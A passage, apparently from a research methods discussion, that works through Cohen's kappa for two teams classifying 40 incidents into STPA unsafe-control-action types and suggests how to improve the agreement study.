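| **Provided unsafely** | 2 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| **Wrong timing or order** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| **Wrong duration** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
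| **Total** | 8 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

The teams agree on 6 + 16 + 3 + 3 = 28 incidents, so p_o = 28/40 = 0.70. To find p_e, we multiply the two teams' totals for each type, add the results and divide by 40²:

p_e = (8×8 + 20×20 + 8×4 + 4×8) / 1,600 = 0.33.

Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55. The teams achieved just over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In four of the 12 disagreements in the table, one team chose timing and the other chose duration. Merging those two types would raise agreement to 32 incidents and kappa to 0.68. A clearer rule for telling them apart might achieve much of the same improvement while keeping both types.

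Kappa also depends on which incidents are chosen. Suppose instead that each team puts 36 of the 40 incidents under "provided unsafely" and the other four under "not provided", and that they agree on 34. Raw agreement is 85 percent, but chance alone would produce 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.17. Published incidents consist mostly of harmful actions, so a sample that included all of them could also have a low kappa despite high agreement.

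Forty incidents would also give an imprecise estimate of kappa. In the first example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.76. With 160 incidents and the same pattern of answers, it would be about half as wide.

Teams with the same training could agree on wrong classifications, so the researchers should include teams that learned STPA from different instructors. In a second round, the teams could receive only the original incident reports, then draw their own control structures and identify the UCAs themselves. If agreement fell sharply, the inconsistency would come mainly from the choice of controllers and commands rather than from the four types.
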